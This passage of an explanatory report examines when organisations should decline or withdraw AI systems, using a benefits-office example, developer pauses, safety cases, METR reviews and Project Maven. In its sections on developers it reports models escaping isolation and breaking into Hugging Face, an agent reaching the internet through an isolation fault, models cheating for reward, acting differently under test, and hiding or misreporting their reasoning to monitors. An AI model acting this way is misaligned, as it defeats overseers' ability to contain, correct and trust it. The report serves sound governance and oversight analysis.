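| Human involvement | 15 reviewers check 1,000 drafts a day | A supervisor cuts off the agent, and caseworkers decide all 1,000 cases |
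| Conditions for it to work | A 48-hour hold, the original documents and six minutes a case | Enough trained caseworkers on the next working day, and files that they can open without the agent |
| Ways it can fail | Reviewers trust the draft, overlook omissions or run out of time | Caseworkers have left or lost practice; nobody notices the update |
| Review plan | Planted errors every week; a full review every six months | The 500-case test every week; an unannounced fallback day every three months |

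The form is useful because the office has to state the conditions that each method depends on. On its current plan, the office would keep enough caseworkers for only 250 cases a day, so it does not meet the conditions in the right-hand column.

Manheim and Homewood also want organisations to record how quickly each failure would do damage, how severe the damage would be and how easily someone could detect the failure. A silent update could affect payments as soon as the first decisions left the 48-hour hold. The weekly test would probably reveal a large rise in errors but miss a small one.

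To judge an organisation's supervision as a whole, they adapt a maturity model from Microsoft:

1. The organisation has not defined its risks and publishes nothing about its controls. Manheim and Homewood would treat any controls it does have as safety-washing.
2. It publicises safeguards based on a patchy view of the risks, and they miss some of the most important ones.
3. It correctly and publicly matches risks to methods of supervision, but does not monitor every important risk.
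4. It also weighs trade-offs and documents suitable safeguards, but only for some stages of the system's life, or without continuous monitoring and planned reviews.
5. It addresses all the relevant risks, including those that others have disclosed in similar systems. It publishes its safeguards before even internal use, watches for new risks and prepares for those that remain.

If the benefits office announced that caseworkers check every decision but had no plan for silent updates, it would be at level 2. It could reach level 3 by publishing accurate forms for its main risks. To reach level 4, it would also have to weigh trade-offs, such as faster decisions against the cost of keeping enough caseworkers.

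A high level is not permission to deploy, because the model rates how an organisation manages supervision, and a well-run organisation may still find a particular system too risky to use. Manheim and Homewood also did not test whether organisations at higher levels cause less harm. The form is more useful than the model for a single decision, because a blank or false entry shows exactly what is missing.

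### The benefits office's decision

If reviewers check every decision, 18.4 errors a day remain, compared with the 20 that caseworkers make now. If an unannounced update doubles the agent's errors, 36.8 remain. The office can detect that change but cannot undo it, because only the provider can restore the earlier model.

The possible loss is much larger than the daily gain. If the update arrived just after the weekly test, the agent would work for five days before the next one, and claimants would suffer (36.8 − 20) × 5 = 84 more errors than if caseworkers had decided their cases. At a gain of 1.6 errors a day, the agent would need more than 52 working days of normal operation to make up for that week. If the reviewers' detection rate also halved, 58.4 errors a day would remain, and the agent would need 120 working days.

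Even that calculation assumes the office can act on the test result. With caseworkers for only 250 cases a day, it would have to either keep the faulty agent running or halt it and leave 750 people a day without a decision.

The office may therefore let the agent decide claims only if caseworkers can take back all the work at once. Under the current plan they cannot, so the office should not use the agent to decide claims.

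It could change the plan. If a caseworker needs 30 minutes to decide a case by hand, 1,000 cases take 500 hours, which would require 72 caseworkers working seven hours each. While the agent was running, 15 could review its drafts and the other 57 could do work that can wait, such as reviewing old overpayments. After a silent update, they would also have to recheck up to 2,000 decisions still on hold, starting with those that stop a payment.

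The office would save nothing on salaries this way, so the case for the agent would depend on whether faster decisions are worth its cost. It would also have to settle the unresolved criterion, so it should postpone the launch by the 47 working days needed for the larger test with planted errors.

If the office cannot keep 72 caseworkers, it can still use the agent to summarise each file, as long as a caseworker opens the original documents and makes the decision. If the provider changed or withdrew the model, the office would work more slowly, but caseworkers would still make the decisions. The requirement to open the documents also matters legally, because the European Commission's exemption for a tool that summarises medical reports depends on a similar requirement.

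Summaries also have risks. A caseworker who reads in a summary that a claimant earns €9,000 may not check the payslip carefully, so the office should first run a trial to see whether caseworkers' error rate stays at 2% or below. It should also avoid cutting staff to match the time saved. If summaries reduced the work from 30 minutes a case to 25, the office could manage with 60 caseworkers. But if it then lost the model, those 60 could decide only 840 cases a day, leaving 160 people a day waiting.

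The office's record of its decision could be short:

- **Decision:** Decline to let the agent decide claims. Use it to summarise files if the trial succeeds.
- **Reason:** The office cannot undo a change to the model, and its caseworkers could take back only 250 of 1,000 cases a day.
- **Decided by:** The head of benefits, after the head of payments vetoed the original plan.
- **Remaining risk:** A misleading summary may cause a caseworker to make a mistake.
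- **Reconsider if:** Caseworkers decide 1,000 cases on an unannounced fallback day, and the larger test shows that no more than 20 errors a day remain after review.
- **Next review:** In six months, or sooner if the model changes.

### How decisions go wrong

#### Sunk cost

An organisation can end up launching a system it would otherwise reject because it has already spent money on it. Suppose the office has spent €2 million on the agent. Launching would cost another €500,000, and the office now expects only €300,000 in benefits, so it would lose another €200,000. The €2 million is gone whatever the office does, though a manager may argue that stopping would waste it.

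The office should leave past spending out of the comparison and ask someone who did not approve that spending to check the figures. Some of the earlier work may still be useful, since the summarising tool could use the same logs and many of the same test cases. NIST's initial go/no-go decision also helps, because it can come before the organisation has spent much.

#### A pilot that never ends

A pilot can turn into a permanent deployment without anyone deciding that it should. If the agent decides 5% of live cases, or 50 a day, it will decide about 6,250 in six months. Two six-month extensions would bring the total to 18,750, even if the agent had never passed the tests for a full launch. Meanwhile, the office may move caseworkers to other jobs because the agent seems to be working well enough.

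OMB exempts a pilot from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI only if the pilot is limited in scale and duration, the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies it, and the agency lets people opt in and out when possible. The benefits office could also set a maximum number of cases and an end date after which the agent loses access to the payment system. A manager who wanted to continue past that date would have to justify it, whereas a pilot without an end date continues until someone objects.

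#### A reviewer added to pass the check

Project teams sometimes discover late that a checklist requires human oversight, and appoint a reviewer to satisfy it. Manheim and Homewood quote the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who write that "humans aren't a regulatory or design patch" for problems in the structure of a system.

Suppose the benefits office appoints one reviewer for all 1,000 daily decisions. In a seven-hour day, she has about 25 seconds for each. A proper check takes six minutes, so she can properly review only 70 cases, or 7%. With the same detection and correction rates as before, the office would correct about 1.5 of the agent's 40 errors and leave 38.5, almost twice as many as its caseworkers make now. The checklist would still show that a human reviews the agent's decisions. The head of benefits can prevent this by asking how many errors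 the reviewer is expected to remove, and refusing to count her as a safeguard until a test confirms the number.

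## When AI developers hold back their own models

The benefits office rejected its agent mainly because the office could not undo a change to the provider's model. A company that develops its own model holds the weights, so it can stop the model or return to an earlier version without anyone's permission.

A developer may not understand the model it has made. Engineers can read every number in the weights without learning why the model acts as it does. They train it towards alignment, which means behaving as its developers intend and accepting human oversight, and then judge from its behaviour whether the training worked. That judgement can be wrong if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges this limitation. Engineers can also read the model's written reasoning, but in August 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said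 that this reasoning is not always an accurate picture of a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### From training to staff use to public release

A developer has to decide several times whether it knows enough about a model to let it do more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy document from November 2026, divides the process into research, use by staff and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company relies on different safeguards and evidence at each one, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the policy:

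| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring | Repeated attempts to break the isolation |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model |
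| Public release | Customers' tasks, files and tools | Alignment, filters and investigation of suspicious users | Wider safety tests, alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

During research, OpenAI does not rely on alignment alone, because the model has not finished its safety training. Much of the research stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. Such a model can learn to cheat if cheating earns a higher score. Research can also involve far more activity than people can follow. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

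OpenAI regards the move to staff use as a large change in risk, since the model can now act on the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before that move, OpenAI replays records of past coding sessions to see how the new model would behave in them. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff a model trained for very long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. Staff use therefore gives a developer evidence it can't get earlier, but it exposes real systems to the model, much as a pilot on live cases would expose real claimants.

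Public release adds many more users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. The developer then has to show that its safeguards hold against determined users as well as against the model's own mistakes.

### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

OpenAI tightened these rules after an incident in July 2026, when its models escaped an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

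OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI had also found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the most serious level in its safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

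A second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September an agent in training gained limited internet access through a fault in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable ("frontier") models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and then added two independent layers of blocks. Later that month it said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

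OpenAI also built a central halt system for its research computers. According to the company's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job. The command acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into the program. If the halt system fails, the models stop too. The delay exists because the machines store each permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If 10,000 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they could take 35,000 actions before the halt took effect.

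The September incident shows that much of the delay in stopping an agent can come before anyone gives the order. Monitoring software flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff did not stop the job for about two and a half hours. If that person had immediately ordered a halt that took 35 seconds, the agent would have run for less than 19 minutes after the behaviour began. Under a rule OpenAI set in August, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. Either the September alert did not have that priority or staff took longer than the rule allows.

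### Safety cases and risk reports

Even hundreds of test results may not show that a model is safe to use. A safety case is meant to connect the results to that conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that the aviation and nuclear power industries already use them.

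Suppose a developer wants to let its staff use a new coding model. The developer's safety case might claim that the model will not leak the company's source code, based on three supporting claims: the model rarely tries to send files outside the company, monitoring would detect an attempt, and staff could halt the model before the files left. Each supporting claim needs its own evidence. A critic can then challenge the weakest one, for instance by showing that a transfer takes 10 seconds and a halt takes 35.

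OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as a goal, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. The developer of a new model has little experience with anything as capable, unlike an aircraft engineer, who can cite decades of flights with similar parts.

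In a risk report, a developer describes the dangers its models pose on a given date and explains why it judges them large or small. Anthropic published a trial version in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe.

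The August 2026 report covers models that existed on 15 July, including "Model 2", which only Anthropic's staff could use. Its section on misalignment resembles a safety case, with eight main claims. Anthropic argues, among other things, that:

- its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal;
- the misalignment it knows about should do little harm;
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely;
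- if a model did have such hidden misalignment, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The last claim is much weaker than the others, so Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on the third. Anthropic bases that claim on its experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones, and its tests of their alignment.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the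 company's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for the agreement also matters. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect, whatever it tends to do. But weakness becomes a less convincing reason each time the developer trains a more capable model, while a reason based on good safeguards might still apply to the new model. METR's conclusion about July therefore gives little reassurance about the models Anthropic has trained since.

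METR reached a similar result on a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the previous edition from February 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

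Outsiders can check only part of this work. For the October review, METR used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR saw much more for a related study, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

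*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto their analysis. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had already argued that such an arrangement would not be a real check, because METR has too few people and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The objection about authority is the most serious, because METR cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model, though its reviews show that it will criticise the company in public.

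### Four ways to release a model

A developer that is unsure about a model has more choices than releasing it or keeping it secret.

| Option | Who can use the model | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone | Many people benefit, and outsiders find faults | Harm can spread quickly, and the developer cannot recall published weights |
| Staged release | A few people first, or everyone but with a weaker version first | The developer can learn before the next stage | Early users may not reveal the worst problems |
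| Release to approved users | Organisations that the developer has checked | People with a good use for a dangerous ability can have it | The developer decides who gets an advantage |
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Outsiders cannot buy access and misuse the model | The model can still do harm, and outsiders learn little about it |

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a model that generates text. In February 2019 it published only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. The lack of misuse could mean that they were right, or that the delay had given people time to prepare. Delaying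 a release only gains time until others build something similar, and by August two graduate students had published their own model of about the same size as the full GPT-2.

Anthropic restricts access by user, offering Claude Mythos to trusted partners and Claude Fable to the public. It kept this split when it released version 5.2 in November 2026, and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. OpenAI likewise reserves some abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences for experts it has vetted.

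Approving users individually suits abilities that help defenders as much as attackers. A hospital's security team and a criminal may ask a model to find the same weakness, and a filter that checks only the request cannot easily tell them apart. The public version must still be safe on its own. Keeping Mythos from the public achieves little if someone can get past Fable's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did before the US government ordered both models withdrawn. Checking users also doesn't prevent harm from a misaligned model, which might do harm while working for an honest customer.

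### What the developers' policies say about stopping

Most large developers have published safety policies that state when they would hold back a model. One element listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the developer has suitable protections.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

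In August, after concluding that Astra might be at the second threshold, the critical level, OpenAI required its strictest security for Astra's training and kept many jobs paused until they met that standard. This delayed the work, but OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public.

The framework's main weakness is the word "sufficiently", which leaves OpenAI's leadership to decide how much risk is small enough. The benefits office, by contrast, set a maximum of 20 errors a day before it saw its results. The framework may also change soon. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

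Anthropic's policy has thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps people develop new biological or chemical weapons. According to the August report, the company had changed both since its previous report. There can be good reasons to change a threshold, since the early ones were guesses about models that did not yet exist. But a developer that moves a threshold as its models approach it should let someone else judge whether the models would have crossed the old one.

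### The dispute over unreleased models

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

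Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

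Mills cites anonymous sources and does not describe the tests or report what share of employees hold these views. OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face break-in supports the claim that internal models can be hard to contain, but it does not rule out that future safeguards could make them safe to release.

### Internal use can be more dangerous than release

Keeping a model inside the company may leave its most dangerous use in place if the fear is that it will act against its developer's intentions. Staff may give it access to source code, other models and the computers that train its successors. Anthropic's August report rates a catastrophe caused by misalignment as more likely to come from use inside the company than from use by customers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the same danger from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

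Internal use has advantages. A company can monitor its own staff's sessions more closely than customers would accept, and criminals cannot simply buy an account. Withholding a model from release is therefore a reasonable response to the risk of misuse by outsiders. If the concern is misalignment, the developer also has to limit what the model may do for staff inside the company, and sometimes stop training it.

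Company policies only partly reflect this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Hansson asks who faces a risk, who benefits and who decides. The developer decides on internal use and benefits from it, but outsiders can face the risk, as Hugging Face did when a model it had never agreed to use broke into its systems.

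### Publicity and commercial advantage

A company can also gain from holding a model back. It can advertise the model's power without letting customers discover its faults, and use the model to build better products before competitors have anything similar.

A model can be dangerous and good for publicity at the same time, so these benefits do not prove that a safety concern is false. A company's actions are better evidence than its motives, which outsiders can't see. A company worried about a model should be willing to restrict its own use of it, say what evidence would allow a release, and let outsiders check its reasons. OpenAI's pauses count in its favour because they delayed its own research as well as its products. Anthropic's redactions are harder to judge. Keeping research methods secret may slow a dangerous race, but it also protects Anthropic's lead and prevents readers from checking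 its claims.

### Competition between developers

A developer that holds back a model may lose customers, investors and researchers to one that does not. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. At that rate, a company that monitors everything can do 100 units of work with the same computers that a rival without monitoring uses to do 120. Pausing puts a company further behind than monitoring does, because its rival keeps working.

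The events of August show this pressure. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to go public. Neither stopped developing frontier models, though both signed a letter calling for the industry to pace its work.

OpenAI paused twice in two months, even though competition makes restraint expensive. Both pauses lasted two weeks or less, so they do not show that a company could hold back its best model for a year while others sold something similar.

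OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that developers act together and that governments change the incentives and help monitor companies. If every developer had to meet the same conditions before continuing a training run, none would fall behind the others by meeting them. This would work only if outsiders could check compliance, including for models that companies never release.

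## Making a refusal hold

An organisation can decline to deploy an AI system and still end up using it. OpenAI always meant its 2026 pauses to be temporary, but an organisation that declines permanently has to keep to its decision while managers, budgets and products change. The benefits office may keep its agent away from claims this year, then find in three years that a supplier has added the same function to the office's case-management software.

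### Why organisations drop AI systems

Most abandoned systems that the public hears about were already in use. Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that organisations had stopped building or using. In 85% of cases the decision came after deployment. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions. Shortages of money, computing power or expertise contributed to only four.

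Their survey of people who work on AI found almost the opposite. The 28 practitioners described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, and five that went ahead although the practitioner thought they should not have. Ethical concerns played a part in three of these 17 cases, while 14 involved development problems such as missing data or poor performance. One team gave up on software for spotting high-risk labour operations because it could not measure what it wanted to predict. Another practitioner warned a client that a system for reading leases might invent details, but the client wanted AI and the project continued. Most practitioners reported no set process for deciding whether to build a system.

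Both samples are biased, so neither can be used to estimate how often organisations abandon AI for ethical reasons. The database relies on public reports of controversies, so it mostly contains systems that were advanced enough to attract attention and that someone had accused of doing harm. A project that a manager cancels in a planning meeting rarely makes the news. The survey recruited volunteers through professional networks, and they were more willing to describe projects that continued than ones that stopped.

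The survey suggests that people who object to a system should also ask what it costs and whether it works. Critics of Alpaca, a Stanford language model, worried about misinformation, but when Stanford withdrew the model, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

Doubts about whether a system works also matter in government. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Half were already in use, and another 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. Many decisions had several causes. Officials' concerns about effectiveness contributed to 31 of the 61, criticism from civil society to 26, critical media coverage to 24 and legal action to 19. The researchers looked for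 publicly visible cases, so they probably missed systems that agencies dropped quietly.

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied how abandonment happens. They traced 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and found six phases:

1. Discovery: people learn that the system exists or that it does harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence about how it works and whom it affects.
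3. Dissemination: they take their concerns to a wider audience.
4. Dialogue: the system's owner responds, or comes under pressure to.
5. Decision: the owner repairs the system, abandons it or changes nothing, unless a court or legislature decides first.
6. Death: the owner moves away from the system, and the people it harmed seek redress.

Phases can repeat, and some campaigns skip one. Campaigns also vary widely in length. Oregon halted a child-welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. Arkansas officials resisted calls to drop an algorithm that cut disabled people's home-care hours. The state abandoned it three years later, after a court ruled against it.

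Of the 40 algorithms, 24 had been abandoned in at least one place by the time of the study. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so this share is not a success rate for campaigns.

### How a rejected system returns

Johnson and colleagues describe what happened to PredPol, a program that predicted crime, as "reincarnation". Los Angeles police stopped using it after public criticism. A month later the company behind it changed its name to Geolitica and dropped "predictive policing" from its slogan. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired Geolitica's intellectual property, and SoundThinking still maintains versions of the algorithms. Palo Alto had also dropped PredPol, but public records showed that the company had contracts with dozens of other American cities.

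Chappidi and Singh found several other ways for a system to come back:

| How it returns | What happened | What the benefits office should watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Under another name | PredPol became Geolitica | An "eligibility assistant" that makes the same decisions as the agent |
| In another place | Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh | Another department that uses the agent on the same claimants |
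| After a pause | Malta stopped a video surveillance programme, then appointed a new board to oversee it years later | A pilot proposed by managers who don't know about the earlier decision |
| With one feature removed | HireVue took facial analysis out of its software for screening job applicants | A revised agent that still depends on a model the office cannot restore |
| Through a supplier | Three practitioners said their organisations had found it cheaper or easier to outsource the work | A software update that adds automatic decisions |

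An organisation that rejected a system because of a fault may be right to use it once someone has fixed the fault. HireVue's change answers the objection that software should not judge people by their faces, but not the objection that software should not screen applicants at all. An organisation can judge whether a change answers its own objection only if it knows why it refused.

The benefits office faces an additional risk because it plans to use AI to summarise files. If the summaries begin to include a recommended decision and busy caseworkers routinely follow it, the AI will in effect be doing the job of the agent that the office declined to deploy, even though no one proposed this.

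### Google and Project Maven

Google's refusal of military work lasted about seven years. In 2018 the company was working on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. That April, nearly 4,000 employees signed a letter to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked him to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (Software Ethics Casebook, *April 2018 Open Letter*). About a dozen employees resigned in May, though *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) put the number at dozens.

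Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 it published AI principles in which it promised not to develop weapons or surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This was less than the staff had asked for. Google said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. It also said it would adapt its approach as it learned, but it didn't specify what would justify a change or who would have to agree to it.

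The Pentagon continued Project Maven without Google. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that Palantir, a data analysis company, won a five-year contract to extend the Maven system to thousands of users. According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026. The staff who wanted to keep Google out of the project succeeded, but this did not stop the technology. Nobody can say whether it would have developed faster with Google's help.

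In February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance (Fortune, 2025). Google's *Responsible AI*, the statement announcing the new principles, points to global competition in AI and argues that democracies should lead its development. Google replaced the ban with a case-by-case test, in which its own managers judge whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks.

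In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The contract says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts say this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

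Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but Google went ahead. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining power, and that Google had made it harder to organise by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. Google's rivals had also accepted similar terms, and the government had punished Anthropic for refusing them. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. Turner recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers had insisted the company would not give in.

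We cannot tell from one company's history which of these causes mattered most, and better procedures might not have stopped leaders who wanted to change course. But the history does show that a published promise is weak when the people who made it can withdraw it alone. A contract can also make it harder to refuse later, so a supplier that might want to withdraw has to secure that right before it signs. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a cloud computing deal with Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the deal bars both companies from shutting down their services there or denying them to particular government bodies.

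### Seven steps after declining

No study has compared refusals that followed the steps below with refusals that did not. The cases above support some of the steps, and the others rest mainly on common sense.

1. **Record the reasons.** The record should describe what the system does, because its name may change. The benefits office wrote that it could not undo a change to the model, and that objection applies equally to an "eligibility assistant" built on a hosted model. Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few owners publicly explained why they had abandoned a system, but nobody has tested whether a written explanation prevents its return.

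2. **Name the conditions for reopening.** Many of the practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey expected their organisations to revisit abandoned projects, for instance when they had "more time". Chappidi and Singh therefore recommend writing down the conditions and keeping them up to date. Their evidence shows that organisations often reconsider, but not that written conditions lead to better decisions. The benefits office has already set two tests for its agent, and a vendor's assurance that the new model is more accurate would meet neither.

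3. **Assign an owner.** Someone has to receive each new proposal and compare it with the record. This should be a post, not a named person, so that the duty passes to a successor. At the benefits office it could be the head of payments, who vetoed the original plan and would gain little from reviving it. The studies do not test this step.

4. **Check purchases.** The history of PredPol and the organisations that turned to outside suppliers both support this step. The office should ask every software supplier whether its product scores, ranks, recommends or decides anything about claimants. It should ask again at each renewal and major update, because a new function may arrive without a new purchase.

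5. **Keep the fallback staffed.** Johnson and colleagues found that organisations could drop a stand-alone chatbot much more easily than a system that other work depended on. When courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to scramble to train human assessors. An office that has declined a system can drift into the same position. Suppose a tenth of the benefits office's 72 caseworkers leave each year and it does not replace them. After two years about 58 would remain, able to decide 812 cases a day, and a manager could argue that the office now had no choice but to use the agent.

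6. **Publish the decision where possible.** If other agencies know about a refusal, they can question the same supplier. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of automated systems, and want any agency that introduces one to explain how it has dealt with earlier failures elsewhere. In the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, owners were more likely to act on criticism made in public than in private. But researchers who rely on public sources will find more cases in which publicity mattered, and this evidence concerns getting a system dropped, not keeping it out. Google's principles were public for years before it changed them. The office may have to leave out security details or a supplier's confidential information.

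7. **Protect staff who object.** Employees may notice a system's return before anyone else does. The protest over Maven shows that they can bring about a refusal, although it doesn't show that protecting them makes one last. The office should give staff a way to raise concerns with someone outside the project, and should not ask them to sign agreements that would stop them speaking about it after they leave.

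Formal protections may not be enough for the last step. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, stopped working after the Pentagon deal and resigned in October 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to Google's military work for both the United States and Israel. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews with Google staff, says that Google claimed to have safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation, but Liguori said people there were afraid to speak.

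Liguori had also signed an agreement never to disparage the company. She spoke publicly anyway, at the risk of a lawsuit. Breese reports that in November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Employees who had stayed silent until then could not have known that.

### Withdrawing from a system already in use

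An organisation that already depends on a system may be unable to switch it off at once. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) proposes "algorithmic resignation", in which an organisation builds limits into a system so that it withdraws in situations the organisation has chosen and leaves the decision to people. The withdrawal can be temporary or permanent, and can range from an on-screen warning to blocking the system's output completely.

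Bhatt and Sargeant suggest basing the limits on three things:

- how well the system performs, so that it withdraws when a case is unlike its training data or its answer is uncertain;
- who is using it, since a junior doctor may benefit from help that a senior one does not need;
- the rules and norms of the work, so that a law firm might allow a chatbot for internal research but not for dealing with clients.

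Suppose the benefits office had launched its agent before testing it and kept only 18 caseworkers, who can decide about 250 cases a day. It could immediately block the agent from 250 of the riskiest cases a day, such as those with foreign documents or disability certificates. If it then hired and trained nine caseworkers a month, each group could take back another 126 cases a day. After six months, the agent would have no claims left to decide.

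Letting the agent withdraw whenever it is uncertain works only if it is generally less certain about the cases it gets wrong. Suppose the office passes the agent's 200 least certain cases each day to caseworkers, and those cases contain 24 of its 40 errors. The agent would make 16 errors in the other 800 cases, and the caseworkers, at their usual error rate of 2%, would make four, for a total of 20. But if the agent were just as certain when it was wrong as when it was right, those 200 cases would contain only about eight of its errors, and the total would be 36. The caseworkers might also make more mistakes than usual, because the cases passed to them would probably be harder.

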